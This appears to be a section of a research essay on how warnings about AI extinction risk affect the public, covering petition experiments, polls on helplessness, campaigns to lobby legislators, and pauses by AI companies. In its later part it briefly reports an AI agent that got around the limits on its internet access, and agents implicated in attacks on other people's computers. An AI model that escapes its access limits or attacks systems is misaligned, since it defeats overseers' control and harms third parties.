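One possible reason is that the politician had already promised to deal with the problem. A reader who believes that someone in power will protect workers may see less need to sign. Researchers could test this by giving some people the same warning without the promise.

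The two statements that reduced willingness to sign both contained good news about the technology. Similarly, in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that support for regulation fell among 2,142 Americans after they read positive messages about AI's environmental impact. Roniger's article, by contrast, was hopeful about people's efforts to reduce the danger, and it increased support for a regulator.

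Only about one in fourteen of those who said they would sign a petition did so, or roughly 3% of the sample. The polling company did not allow the researchers to show the link straight after the question, so it appeared on the last screen. People then had to leave the survey for Change.org and sign publicly.

The balanced petition received 52% of the actual signatures, compared with 36% for the pessimistic petition and 12% for the optimistic one. Choices in the control group had been more even, with 17% of people choosing the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. Supporters of the balanced petition seem to have been the most likely to sign as they had said they would, although the figures for choices cover only the control group.

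Battiston and colleagues could count how many people in each group clicked the link, but they could not match signatures with the statements people had read. The experiment therefore shows how warnings affected what people said they would do, but not whether the pessimistic statement produced more real signatures than the others.

The researchers calculate that 3% of the US population would amount to 6.8 million signatures. Getting that many would require nearly every American to complete the survey and find the link at the end. The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no lasting effect of the statements on policy views.

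Social Change Lab got over a quarter of its participants to sign, compared with 3% here. The studies differed in country, year and petition, so no single cause can explain the gap. But the gap is far larger than the roughly three-point change in willingness that any statement produced in Battiston's experiment. How and when a campaigner asks for a signature may well matter more than which warning comes before the request.

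### A real incident in place of a prediction

The Engagious focus groups of July and August 2026 were much smaller and did not require anyone to act, but they may help explain why warnings of catastrophe do poorly. The first-round script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. Engagious had expected people to take catastrophe seriously if they first heard about present problems, but concluded that they also needed a real example of harm.

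The second script differed in other ways too, for example by including an admission that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film, so the improvement may not be due to the incident alone. Still, disbelief explains the July result more simply than fear of death does, since the people who rejected the warning called it implausible.

Participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Both groups accepted the danger but questioned the remedy,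 and a more frightening description of AI would not have resolved their doubts.

### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that campaigners should start with harms closer to people's everyday lives, because the public could stop companies from weakening AI laws if it organised, but it will not organise around extinction. Some people who do not share this worry about extinction reach a similar conclusion. A speaker quoted in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* wants people to see AI as an issue in their "material lives" instead of an "abstract tech thing".

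Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack that PauseAI condemned, and suggests that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of warning about extinction before building a broad movement that could turn anxiety and anger into political action. One attack is weak evidence, but the argument is worth taking seriously, because someone who is persuaded by a warning that everybody is about to die, and is offered nothing useful and lawful to do, has to work out a response alone.

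At least some people seem to respond to talk of extinction, although Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it. In an Opinium poll published in September 2026, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Most of them had cut down without stopping, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. These people were describing their own behaviour and guessing at its cause, so the true figure could be much lower. Using AI less is also a private act, which does nothing directly to change the law.

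The right opening also depends on the audience. The LessWrong post accepts that ControlAI, a small campaign group, used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back safety measures. Unlike most voters, a legislator can respond to a warning by proposing a law.

A serious objection to leading with milder harms is that people may demand the wrong policies. Someone angry about her electricity bill wants the data centre to go elsewhere, and a translator who fears for his income may want retraining. A government could satisfy both without preventing any company from training a dangerous model.

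*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses the case of Molly Russell as an example of a warning that led to action. After her death, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Britain's Online Safety Act followed, and it covered far more than that one problem. On this view, the public supplies the pressure and experts turn it into sound law. Such law may include testing, incident reports and independent oversight, which also reduce the larger dangers. The paper concedes that this overlap is the least proven part of its argument, and a single success does not show how often narrow campaigns lead to broad laws.

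How much the objection matters depends on what campaigners want. The Engagious groups suggest that voters will support testing and incident reports without believing in catastrophe. But a pause in development or a ban on superintelligence would cost a great deal, and is hard to justify by the price of electricity. People who joined a campaign because of their electricity bills might leave as soon as a company offered to pay those bills.

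Leading with milder harms can also mislead people about the speaker's motives. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship for online creators, part of a wider effort by people in AI safety to convince the public that superintelligence could end civilisation. The fellowship required 60% of the creators' content during those weeks to be about AI's effects on society, such as automation at work. A viewer who watches a video about office jobs and later learns that its backers are mainly worried about extinction may feel tricked, and opponents would readily encourage that feeling.

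A campaigner who worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly begin with jobs and reach extinction ten minutes later, as the Engagious script did. But if she thinks job losses are trivial and mentions them only to draw people in, she is deceiving her audience, even if every fact in her talk is true.

A warning can be open about extinction and still describe specific dangers. According to forum accounts of Social Change Lab's trial, reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. Perhaps this is because the text on warfare showed them how machines could come to kill people, which a bare statement that humanity might die out does not.

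## Do people feel helpless about AI, and is alarm the cause?

Pollsters often ask whether people worry about AI, but seldom whether they think they can do anything about it. When pollsters have asked about control, most people have said they have little. It is much harder to tell whether frightening warnings cause this feeling, because the same people also hear that AI is inevitable, have few ways to influence it, and may already have distrusted governments and companies.

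### What people say about control

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives. Only 13% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit", while 30% said "some", 40% said "not too much" and 17% said "none". Asked about their control over how AI is used in their lives, 17% were comfortable with the amount they had and 61% wanted more, up from 55% in 2024.

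These questions come closer to measuring helplessness than a question about worry does, but they concern AI in a person's own life. A woman whose bank screens loan applications with AI might answer "none" and still believe that voters could get a law passed. Her neighbour, who avoids chatbots and smart speakers, might answer "quite a bit" and so count as having control by Pew's measure, even though he believes that nobody can stop companies from building a dangerous model.

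Worry and people's sense of control also vary differently with age. The table combines figures from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), Pew's report on the same survey, with June 2026 figures from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Age | Had heard a lot about AI, 2025 | Little or no control, 2025 | More concerned than excited, 2025 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
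|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 62% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 51% | 50% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 61% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 74% | 56% | 59% |

In 2025 the oldest group was 9 points more likely than the youngest to be mainly concerned, but 32 points more likely to report little or no control. Adults under 30 had heard the most about AI and felt the most control over it. Their concern rose by 8 points over the next year. Pew's 2026 analysis covers concern and jobs but not control, so it can't show whether young people also came to feel less in control.

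Other surveys of young people have measured emotions. Gallup questioned 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026. The share who said AI made them excited had fallen from 36% to 22% in a year, and the share who felt hopeful from 27% to 18%, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). IT-Online reports that anger had risen from 22% to 31% and that slightly more than four in ten were anxious. None of these feelings is helplessness, and anger often accompanies protest. An interview about the survey in Education Week (2026) describes something closer to compulsion, in which students may be nervous or angry about AI but still recognise that they will have to know it for their education and work.

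*AI*, by Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults in Britain. Most thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. This is the closest question in these surveys to one about inevitability, though someone who can't avoid AI may still think the public can change how it develops. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 48% of the public would rather avoid AI and 43% expected to use it in future. The two figures add up to only 91%, so they could describe entirely different people. They therefore don't establish that people are resigned to AI, though the university says that people expect to use it "anyway".

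Even the trend in worry depends on how the question is worded. Pew found that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports polling in which the share who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten.

### Dogs, rats and control

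Psychologists have a theory that a lack of control makes people and animals give up. It began in 1967, when Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks in a harness. One group could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. A second group received the same shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing. A third group received none. The next day the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape in at least nine of ten trials. None of the dogs that had been able to stop them failed that often.

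Both groups had received the same shocks, so the shocks alone could not explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, and carried that expectation into a new situation where it was false. They called this *learned helplessness*. To undo it, the researchers had to drag the dogs over the barrier again and again before the animals began to jump by themselves.

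In 1978 Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale adapted the theory to people and distinguished *personal helplessness*, the belief that others could solve a problem but you can't, from *universal helplessness*, the belief that nobody could. Universal helplessness is close to fatalism. Pew's question doesn't separate it from personal helplessness.

In 2016, after decades of research on rats, Maier and Seligman said they had originally got their theory of learned helplessness backwards. Passivity is the unlearned reaction to prolonged suffering, and animals have to learn that they have control. Long-lasting shocks activate cells in the brainstem that make a rat passive. If the rat can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex during the shocks, rats that could stop the shocks still behaved afterwards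 like rats that could not.

The two versions of the theory make different predictions about who will feel helpless about AI. Under the original, the people most at risk are those who have tried to change something and failed, such as a campaigner whose petitions went unanswered. Someone who has only read frightening articles has learned nothing about what her own efforts achieve. Under the revised version, years of distress could make her passive even if she never tried anything, unless she had some experience of control. Under both, a small success of her own should help her more than reassurance. But a news article is much milder than an electric shock, and a reader can stop reading, so these predictions are guesses until someone tests them on people.

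The theory also distinguishes real powerlessness from imagined powerlessness. The dogs in the harness were right that they could not stop the shocks. Their mistake came later, in the box, where they could have escaped. If an ordinary parent can't affect what a laboratory trains next year, she isn't mistaken to give up on that. The harm comes if she also stays away from the school board meeting about chatbots, where she might have had some influence. A survey of learned helplessness would have to ask her about both the laboratory and the school board.

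### Is alarm to blame?

Therapists provide the most vivid evidence that warnings leave people feeling powerless. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, says fears about AI have become a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry, according to The Week. Yuxin Sun, a psychologist, says the dread some people express often comes from feeling that they have lost control and any sense of meaning. These accounts describe people who sought help, so they can't show how common the feeling is among everyone else. The therapists also don't all blame talk of catastrophe. Justin Matthews, who spoke to CBS News, attributed much of the anxiety to uncertainty in the job market.

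Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 40% in August 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while the share who felt little or no control went from 59% to 57%. If alarm were the main cause, people should have felt less control as they heard more about AI. The comparison between age groups doesn't fit that explanation either, but education fits it slightly. People with postgraduate degrees had heard more about AI than people who had not gone beyond high school, and were somewhat more likely to report little or no control (62% against 54%).

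Fear of losing control of machines was also a minority concern. Pew asked some of the people who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason. About 27% mentioned damage to human abilities and relationships, while 9% mentioned AI taking over and 8% a lack of control over it. These figures all predate the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so stronger alarm in 2026 may have had effects they don't show.

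The experiments on messages about AI have mostly measured belief in the danger and support for policies. To test whether alarm causes helplessness, researchers could give a warning to half of a large sample, then ask everyone whether they, or anyone at all, could help prevent a catastrophe. The warning would have caused personal helplessness if the people who received it were more likely to doubt that they could help, and universal helplessness if they were more likely to doubt that anyone could.

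### Inevitability, power and distrust

Warnings about AI often come with a claim that nobody can stop it, and that claim may do more damage than the warning. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but can't stop. Journalists make similar claims. The columnist in TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* calls himself neither a doomer nor a booster, but says that AI development "is unlikely to slow down or stop" and that the White House will block regulation. Readers who accept Amodei's claim can still see a point in safety rules, though hardly in a pause, while those who accept the columnist's have little reason to campaign for either. Such claims are convenient for companies that want to keep developing AI, and they can be self-fulfilling if they discourage people from trying to slow or regulate it.

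There is little direct evidence on how many people believe this. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among those who expected AI's effects on the country to be very negative, the figure was 83% (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). This is some evidence against the idea that the most pessimistic people are fatalists, although someone who thinks it is too late to act can still blame the government for not acting sooner.

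An experiment could test whether alarm or talk of inevitability makes people feel helpless by varying both. Some people would read that AI poses a mild danger and others that it poses a grave one. Within each group, half would then read statements from executives that nobody can stop AI, and half would read about a technology that governments did restrict, such as human cloning. If talk of inevitability is the cause, people who read the executives' statements should feel helpless even when the danger is described as mild, whereas if alarm is the cause, people who read about a grave danger should feel helpless even after reading about the restrictions on cloning.

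People may also feel powerless because they have little actual control over AI. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, an online survey of 5,154 adults from July 2026, 31% of employed people said that their job requires them to use AI. For them, "not too much" control is an accurate description of their working conditions. Many people don't find political routes promising either. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. An NBC News poll found that voters trusted neither party to handle the issues AI will create, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025)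 shows that even AI experts, who are unlikely to misunderstand the technology, rarely say they have much control over AI in their own lives.

The survey in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) hints at how people respond when AI brings something they might be able to stop. Annenberg questioned largely the same people in the spring and summer of 2026. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. People did not become more pessimistic about AI over the same months. The share who expected it to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Opposition to data centres may simply have grown because people heard more about electricity bills, and Annenberg did not ask whether they thought they could stop one.

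A lottery would give a cleaner test. If a government drew the members of a citizens' assembly on AI at random from a list of volunteers, researchers could compare the members with the volunteers who were not chosen. Both groups would see the same headlines, so if the members came to feel more able to influence AI than the others, the reason would be taking part in the assembly.

A real lack of influence is a better-supported explanation of Pew's results than alarm. But Pew's question favours that explanation because it asks about AI in people's own lives, which is likely to make them think of employers, banks and search engines before extinction.

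The remaining possibility is that people who are already anxious or distrustful seek out alarming news and would have felt powerless without it. There is good evidence that distrust doesn't simply follow the warnings. Rutgers reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, after the presidency had changed hands, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at 46%. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats also became more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. If warnings about AI had produced the distrust, it is hard to see why Republicans would have become more confident in those two years.

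There is less evidence that anxious people look for alarming news. Therapists say that distress over AI can be more intense in people who already have an anxiety disorder, and the advice on CBS not to research AI out of fear implies that some clients do. Researchers could measure people's trust and anxiety, then let half of them choose between an alarming article and a calm one and randomly assign one of the two articles to each of the others. The results would support this explanation if anxious people chose the alarming article more often, but people assigned to read it felt no more powerless than those assigned the calm one.

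### "Death with Dignity"

People who already expect AI to kill everyone pose a different problem, because they have usually considered the proposed remedies and don't believe they would work. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced on the forum LessWrong that the institute had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making advanced AI safe, or even try very hard to. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He posted this on April Fools' Day and left readers to decide whether to treat it as a joke.

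Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, an action that raises it from *p*₁ to *p*₂ earns

log₂(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)) − log₂(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁))

bits of dignity. Going from 1% to 2% earns about one bit, and so does going from one in a million to two in a million. Going from 50% to 51% earns only 0.06. The score therefore gives someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless something she can still achieve. In Witte's terms, it restores response efficacy by changing the goal.

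If two projects start from the same chance of survival, the one that raises it more earns more dignity, so the score ranks them correctly. But the score doesn't show how small the gain may be. One bit of dignity adds a ten-thousandth as much to the chance of survival when that chance starts at one in a million as when it starts at 1%. That difference matters to a researcher deciding whether to give up evenings with her children.

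In much of the post, Yudkowsky argued against false hope. He had noticed people reasoning that they were doomed unless some convenient assumption held, so they might as well assume it and work on that basis. But they rarely stop at one assumption. A plan that needs three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, can work in only one case in a thousand, and its author has stopped paying attention to the other 999, where an unexpected opportunity might turn up. He also warned that desperate people talk themselves into extreme and unethical acts that would not work. Someone who aims at dignity has less reason to take such gambles.

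Some readers replied that the framing would demoralise the people whose work was most needed. Within days Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on AI risk, answered with a post called "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that could still win a nearly lost game, and a good player acts as if it will be drawn. Ladish thought this approach led people to act much as Yudkowsky advised, without sounding like surrender. The AI researcher Alex Turner objected to dignity points as motivation, arguing that people care about one another's lives, not a score.

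Ladish's version is surely easier to live with, but it brings back part of the problem Yudkowsky described. A card player knows which cards are left in the deck, but nobody knows which outs exist for AI, so a researcher could pick a comforting one and spend ten years on it. Yudkowsky's version has the opposite weakness, because a reader who skims it may take away only that humanity is going to die.

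The argument was about motivation, which neither side had measured. Yudkowsky, though not a typical reader of his own post, kept campaigning for humanity's survival after writing that it was unattainable. In 2023 he called for an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the general public.

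## What have individuals been asked to do about AI, and what has it achieved?

Organisers have asked most people who worry about AI to do small things, such as writing to a legislator, joining a march, opposing a local data centre or cancelling a chatbot subscription. They ask more of AI company employees, who may have to risk their careers. Almost all of these actions aim at a structural solution, but it is much harder to tell whether they have brought one closer than to count the people who take part.

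### Writing to legislators

The campaign group ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence and gives people online tools for writing to their representatives. In its report on 2025, ControlAI counted more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States, or about five each. ControlAI's page on its American work gives a total of over 195,000.

These are the campaign's own figures, and they count messages sent. The best estimate of what the messages achieved comes from an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of British legislatures, 93 of them at Westminster, had signed ControlAI's statement, which recognises the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated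 five to ten of those signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If an email takes ten minutes, each signature took volunteers between 170 and 330 hours.

Most of the other signatures came from meetings. Only about three ControlAI staff worked on the British parliaments, but roughly half of the politicians they briefed who did not already support the campaign went on to sign. The two authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest. They also argue for more money for briefings, so they have little reason to exaggerate the emails' effect.

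Letters may do more as part of a larger campaign. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs in favour of a binding climate law. Some 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, the government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But signing a motion commits an MP to very little, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real. The assessment also covers a Greenpeace campaign that collected 223,737 pledges from voters before the 2024 election but sent only 10,315 emails to candidates. It compares only well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so it can't show how often such campaigns fail.

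An experiment gives better evidence that contacting a legislator can work. In 2015 the political scientists Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole reported that phone calls from constituents to randomly chosen Michigan state legislators about a bill raised a legislator's chance of voting for it by about 12 percentage points. That was an ordinary state bill, and a ban on superintelligence would face much stronger opposition.

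ControlAI now has bills to write about. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who supports the campaign, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government refused, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The bill's next debate was scheduled for 13 November, but a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law against the government's wishes.

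On 23 September Senator Sanders introduced the American bill he had promised, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a matching one the next day. The bills would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules in place, and permanently ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes both as still in committee after the November elections. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their prospects have improved, because Democrats won both chambers and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants it at the top of the party's agenda. But President Trump rejects a slowdown and could veto any such bill.

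### Marches, local votes and cancelled subscriptions

On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, by the organisers' count in a press release from PauseAI (2026). They wanted the chief executives of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. Under the conditions in the invitation, PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, every other company and country would have to pause at the same time, and independent auditors would check that they had. PauseAI sees such statements as a first step towards a binding international agreement.

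Marchers in San Francisco made nearly the same demand in July. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) says he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general but was impressed by such a precise demand. Accepting it would commit an executive to little, since he wouldn't have to stop until everyone else did. But Amodei has not accepted it, and at the end of November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

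Protests can change policy. The economist Andreas Madestam and his colleagues showed this in a 2013 study of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain, which was unrelated to politics, kept people at home in some places, so the researchers could compare wet and dry areas almost as if they had run an experiment. Where the weather was good, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes the next year, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. However, those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people and could work through a major party. A march of 300 has neither advantage, although it introduces worried people to one another. The London march ended with an assembly where participants discussed their fears in small groups, according to Transformer.

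Opponents of data centres have had much more success. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. The voters' effect is clear in these cases because their votes decided the result.

The votes' effect on the larger danger is less clear. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services, and the structural changes they won concern planning and the cost of power. ControlAI does not support halting data centres because it believes this would not address the risk of extinction. A company that one county turns away can build in another. If enough counties refused, computing power would become scarcer and development might slow, but that would take far more than 33 votes.

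A person who cancels a chatbot subscription hopes to put financial pressure on an AI company. Some Britons in the Opinium poll said they had already cut down, but the companies are now very hard to hurt this way. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November. If a million people each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, the company would lose $240 million a year, or 0.3% of what it raised. Some of them would also switch to a competitor, which would not slow the race. A boycott might work better if it made the same demand of every company, as the marchers did, and if customers promised to return to whichever one agreed.

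### Resigning, staying and signing

Anthropic can presumably replace Jacob Coxon, so the effect of his resignation depends mainly on who listened to him. Andrea Miotti claims in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Coxon's warning "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up". Miotti founded ControlAI and was promoting a ban at the time, and his campaign's earlier progress slightly weakens his claim. More than 110 British politicians had already backed the campaign by the end of 2025. In March 2026 Sobel and other MPs proposed giving ministers the power to shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. Sobel introduced his bill at about the time Coxon resigned, so ControlAI must have drafted it earlier. Coxon may have made more politicians pay attention, but he cannot have started the campaign for a ban.

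Jeffrey Ladish, another former employee, has had more time to build on his resignation. He left Anthropic in 2022 and later launched Palisade Research, which studies how AI can escape human control and explains the results to policymakers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he has since appeared in a popular video with Sanders. His work since leaving is probably a better guide to what a resignation can achieve than a week of headlines, although few people who resign can find donors to pay for their next job.

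Worried researchers who stay at AI companies hope to change decisions from inside, and there is some evidence that they can. OpenAI halted the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If all the worried researchers had resigned, there might have been nobody left to raise those concerns.

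In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes another kind of influence. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If this is true, scarce specialists can influence several companies by accepting one job and telling the others why. But Amodei is also describing how his own company attracts staff, and he gives no examples that an outsider could check.

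Insiders may also lose their independence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk becoming "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would badly hurt the companies. An employee could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave.

Signing a letter lets employees speak out together without giving up their jobs. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026 with over 1,100 signatures. Its signatories ask the US government to lead an international effort to slow AI development, with a new body to regulate it, according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. They recognise that no single employee or company can set the pace. Signing together also spreads the risk, since a company can dismiss one critic more easily than hundreds.

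### Why each company waits for the others

A company deciding whether to pause faces much the same problem as an engineer who expects her colleagues to carry on without her. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause work on their most powerful models. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and safety.

| | B pauses | B continues |
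|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too, or 4 by continuing and taking the lead. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing, because it loses customers while the danger remains, or 1 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

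The scores might be different if the companies feared a catastrophe more. Suppose a joint pause were worth 5 to each instead of 3. A company would then want to pause if it expected its rival to pause, but not otherwise. If *p* is the probability that the rival pauses, a company can expect 5*p* from pausing and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from continuing. Pausing is better when *p* is more than one half.

A conditional promise of the kind the marchers want could help companies with these values, because public statements and independent auditors would make each more confident that the other will stop. It would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where each company would still gain by breaking its promise. A law could solve that problem by penalizing any company that continued. With a penalty worth 2, A would pause whatever B did, because it would get 3 instead of 2 if B paused, and 0 instead of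 −1 if B continued.

Two companies are easier to coordinate than a dozen in several countries, and real companies can also slow down without stopping. Competition law is also an obstacle, because it generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

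### What the companies have promised and done

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. We would expect this from the table, since a company that keeps an unconditional promise risks pausing alone. It also shows that relying on a voluntary pledge is risky, because Anthropic could withdraw this one without breaking any law.

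OpenAI has paused on its own more than once. In August it announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September an agent got around the limits on its internet access, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. These pauses do not fit the table well, since no competitor had agreed to stop. The most likely reason for them is that accidents had made it riskier for OpenAI to continue, because a company whose agents are attacking other people's computers risks lawsuits and investigations whatever its rivals do.

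In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Amodei asked companies to admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, then to agree on common standards and limits. He also asked governments to coordinate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, so in this case one company's example seems to have worked. But admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. It could make a later pause easier, because it would help companies tell whether a competitor had really stopped. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

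On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both are small steps towards what the employees' letter asked for, but neither limits how fast anyone can develop AI.

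Most recently, on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Even six weeks matters competitively, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But in September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. He now also wants a law that would let regulators block the training of dangerous models, which would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

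### Did campaigners cause any of this?

In a September essay, Amodei named two developments that had convinced him of the need to slow down: AI's growing ability to build better AI, and the Hugging Face attack. He did not mention marches or letters from the public among his reasons. A chief executive may not want to admit that critics influenced him, but both reasons are plausible, and the essay followed the attack by about two months.

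Employees have a better claim to influence. The title of Amodei's essay echoes their July letter, and he links to the letter's website where he first uses the phrase "pacing the frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Altman saying that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. This suggests that the letter gave executives a name for the idea and perhaps some assurance that their staff would support it, though they might have reached the same position without it.

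Legislators were also reacting to events. A Turkish news report, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, attributes their growing awareness of the danger largely to the Hugging Face attack, and adds that ControlAI advised on the American bill. The attack gave politicians a reason to act, and in Britain ControlAI already had a bill and the sympathy of more than a hundred politicians. That bill might have attracted little notice if the attack hadn't happened, but politicians might have asked for something else without ControlAI's campaign.

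A researcher could test this by comparing similar legislators whom ControlAI had and had not briefed before July to see which later supported a bill. ControlAI could make the test stronger by choosing at random whom to brief first. Until someone runs such a test, the signatures and draft bills are the campaign's clearest achievements.

### Is it all futile, or all marketing?

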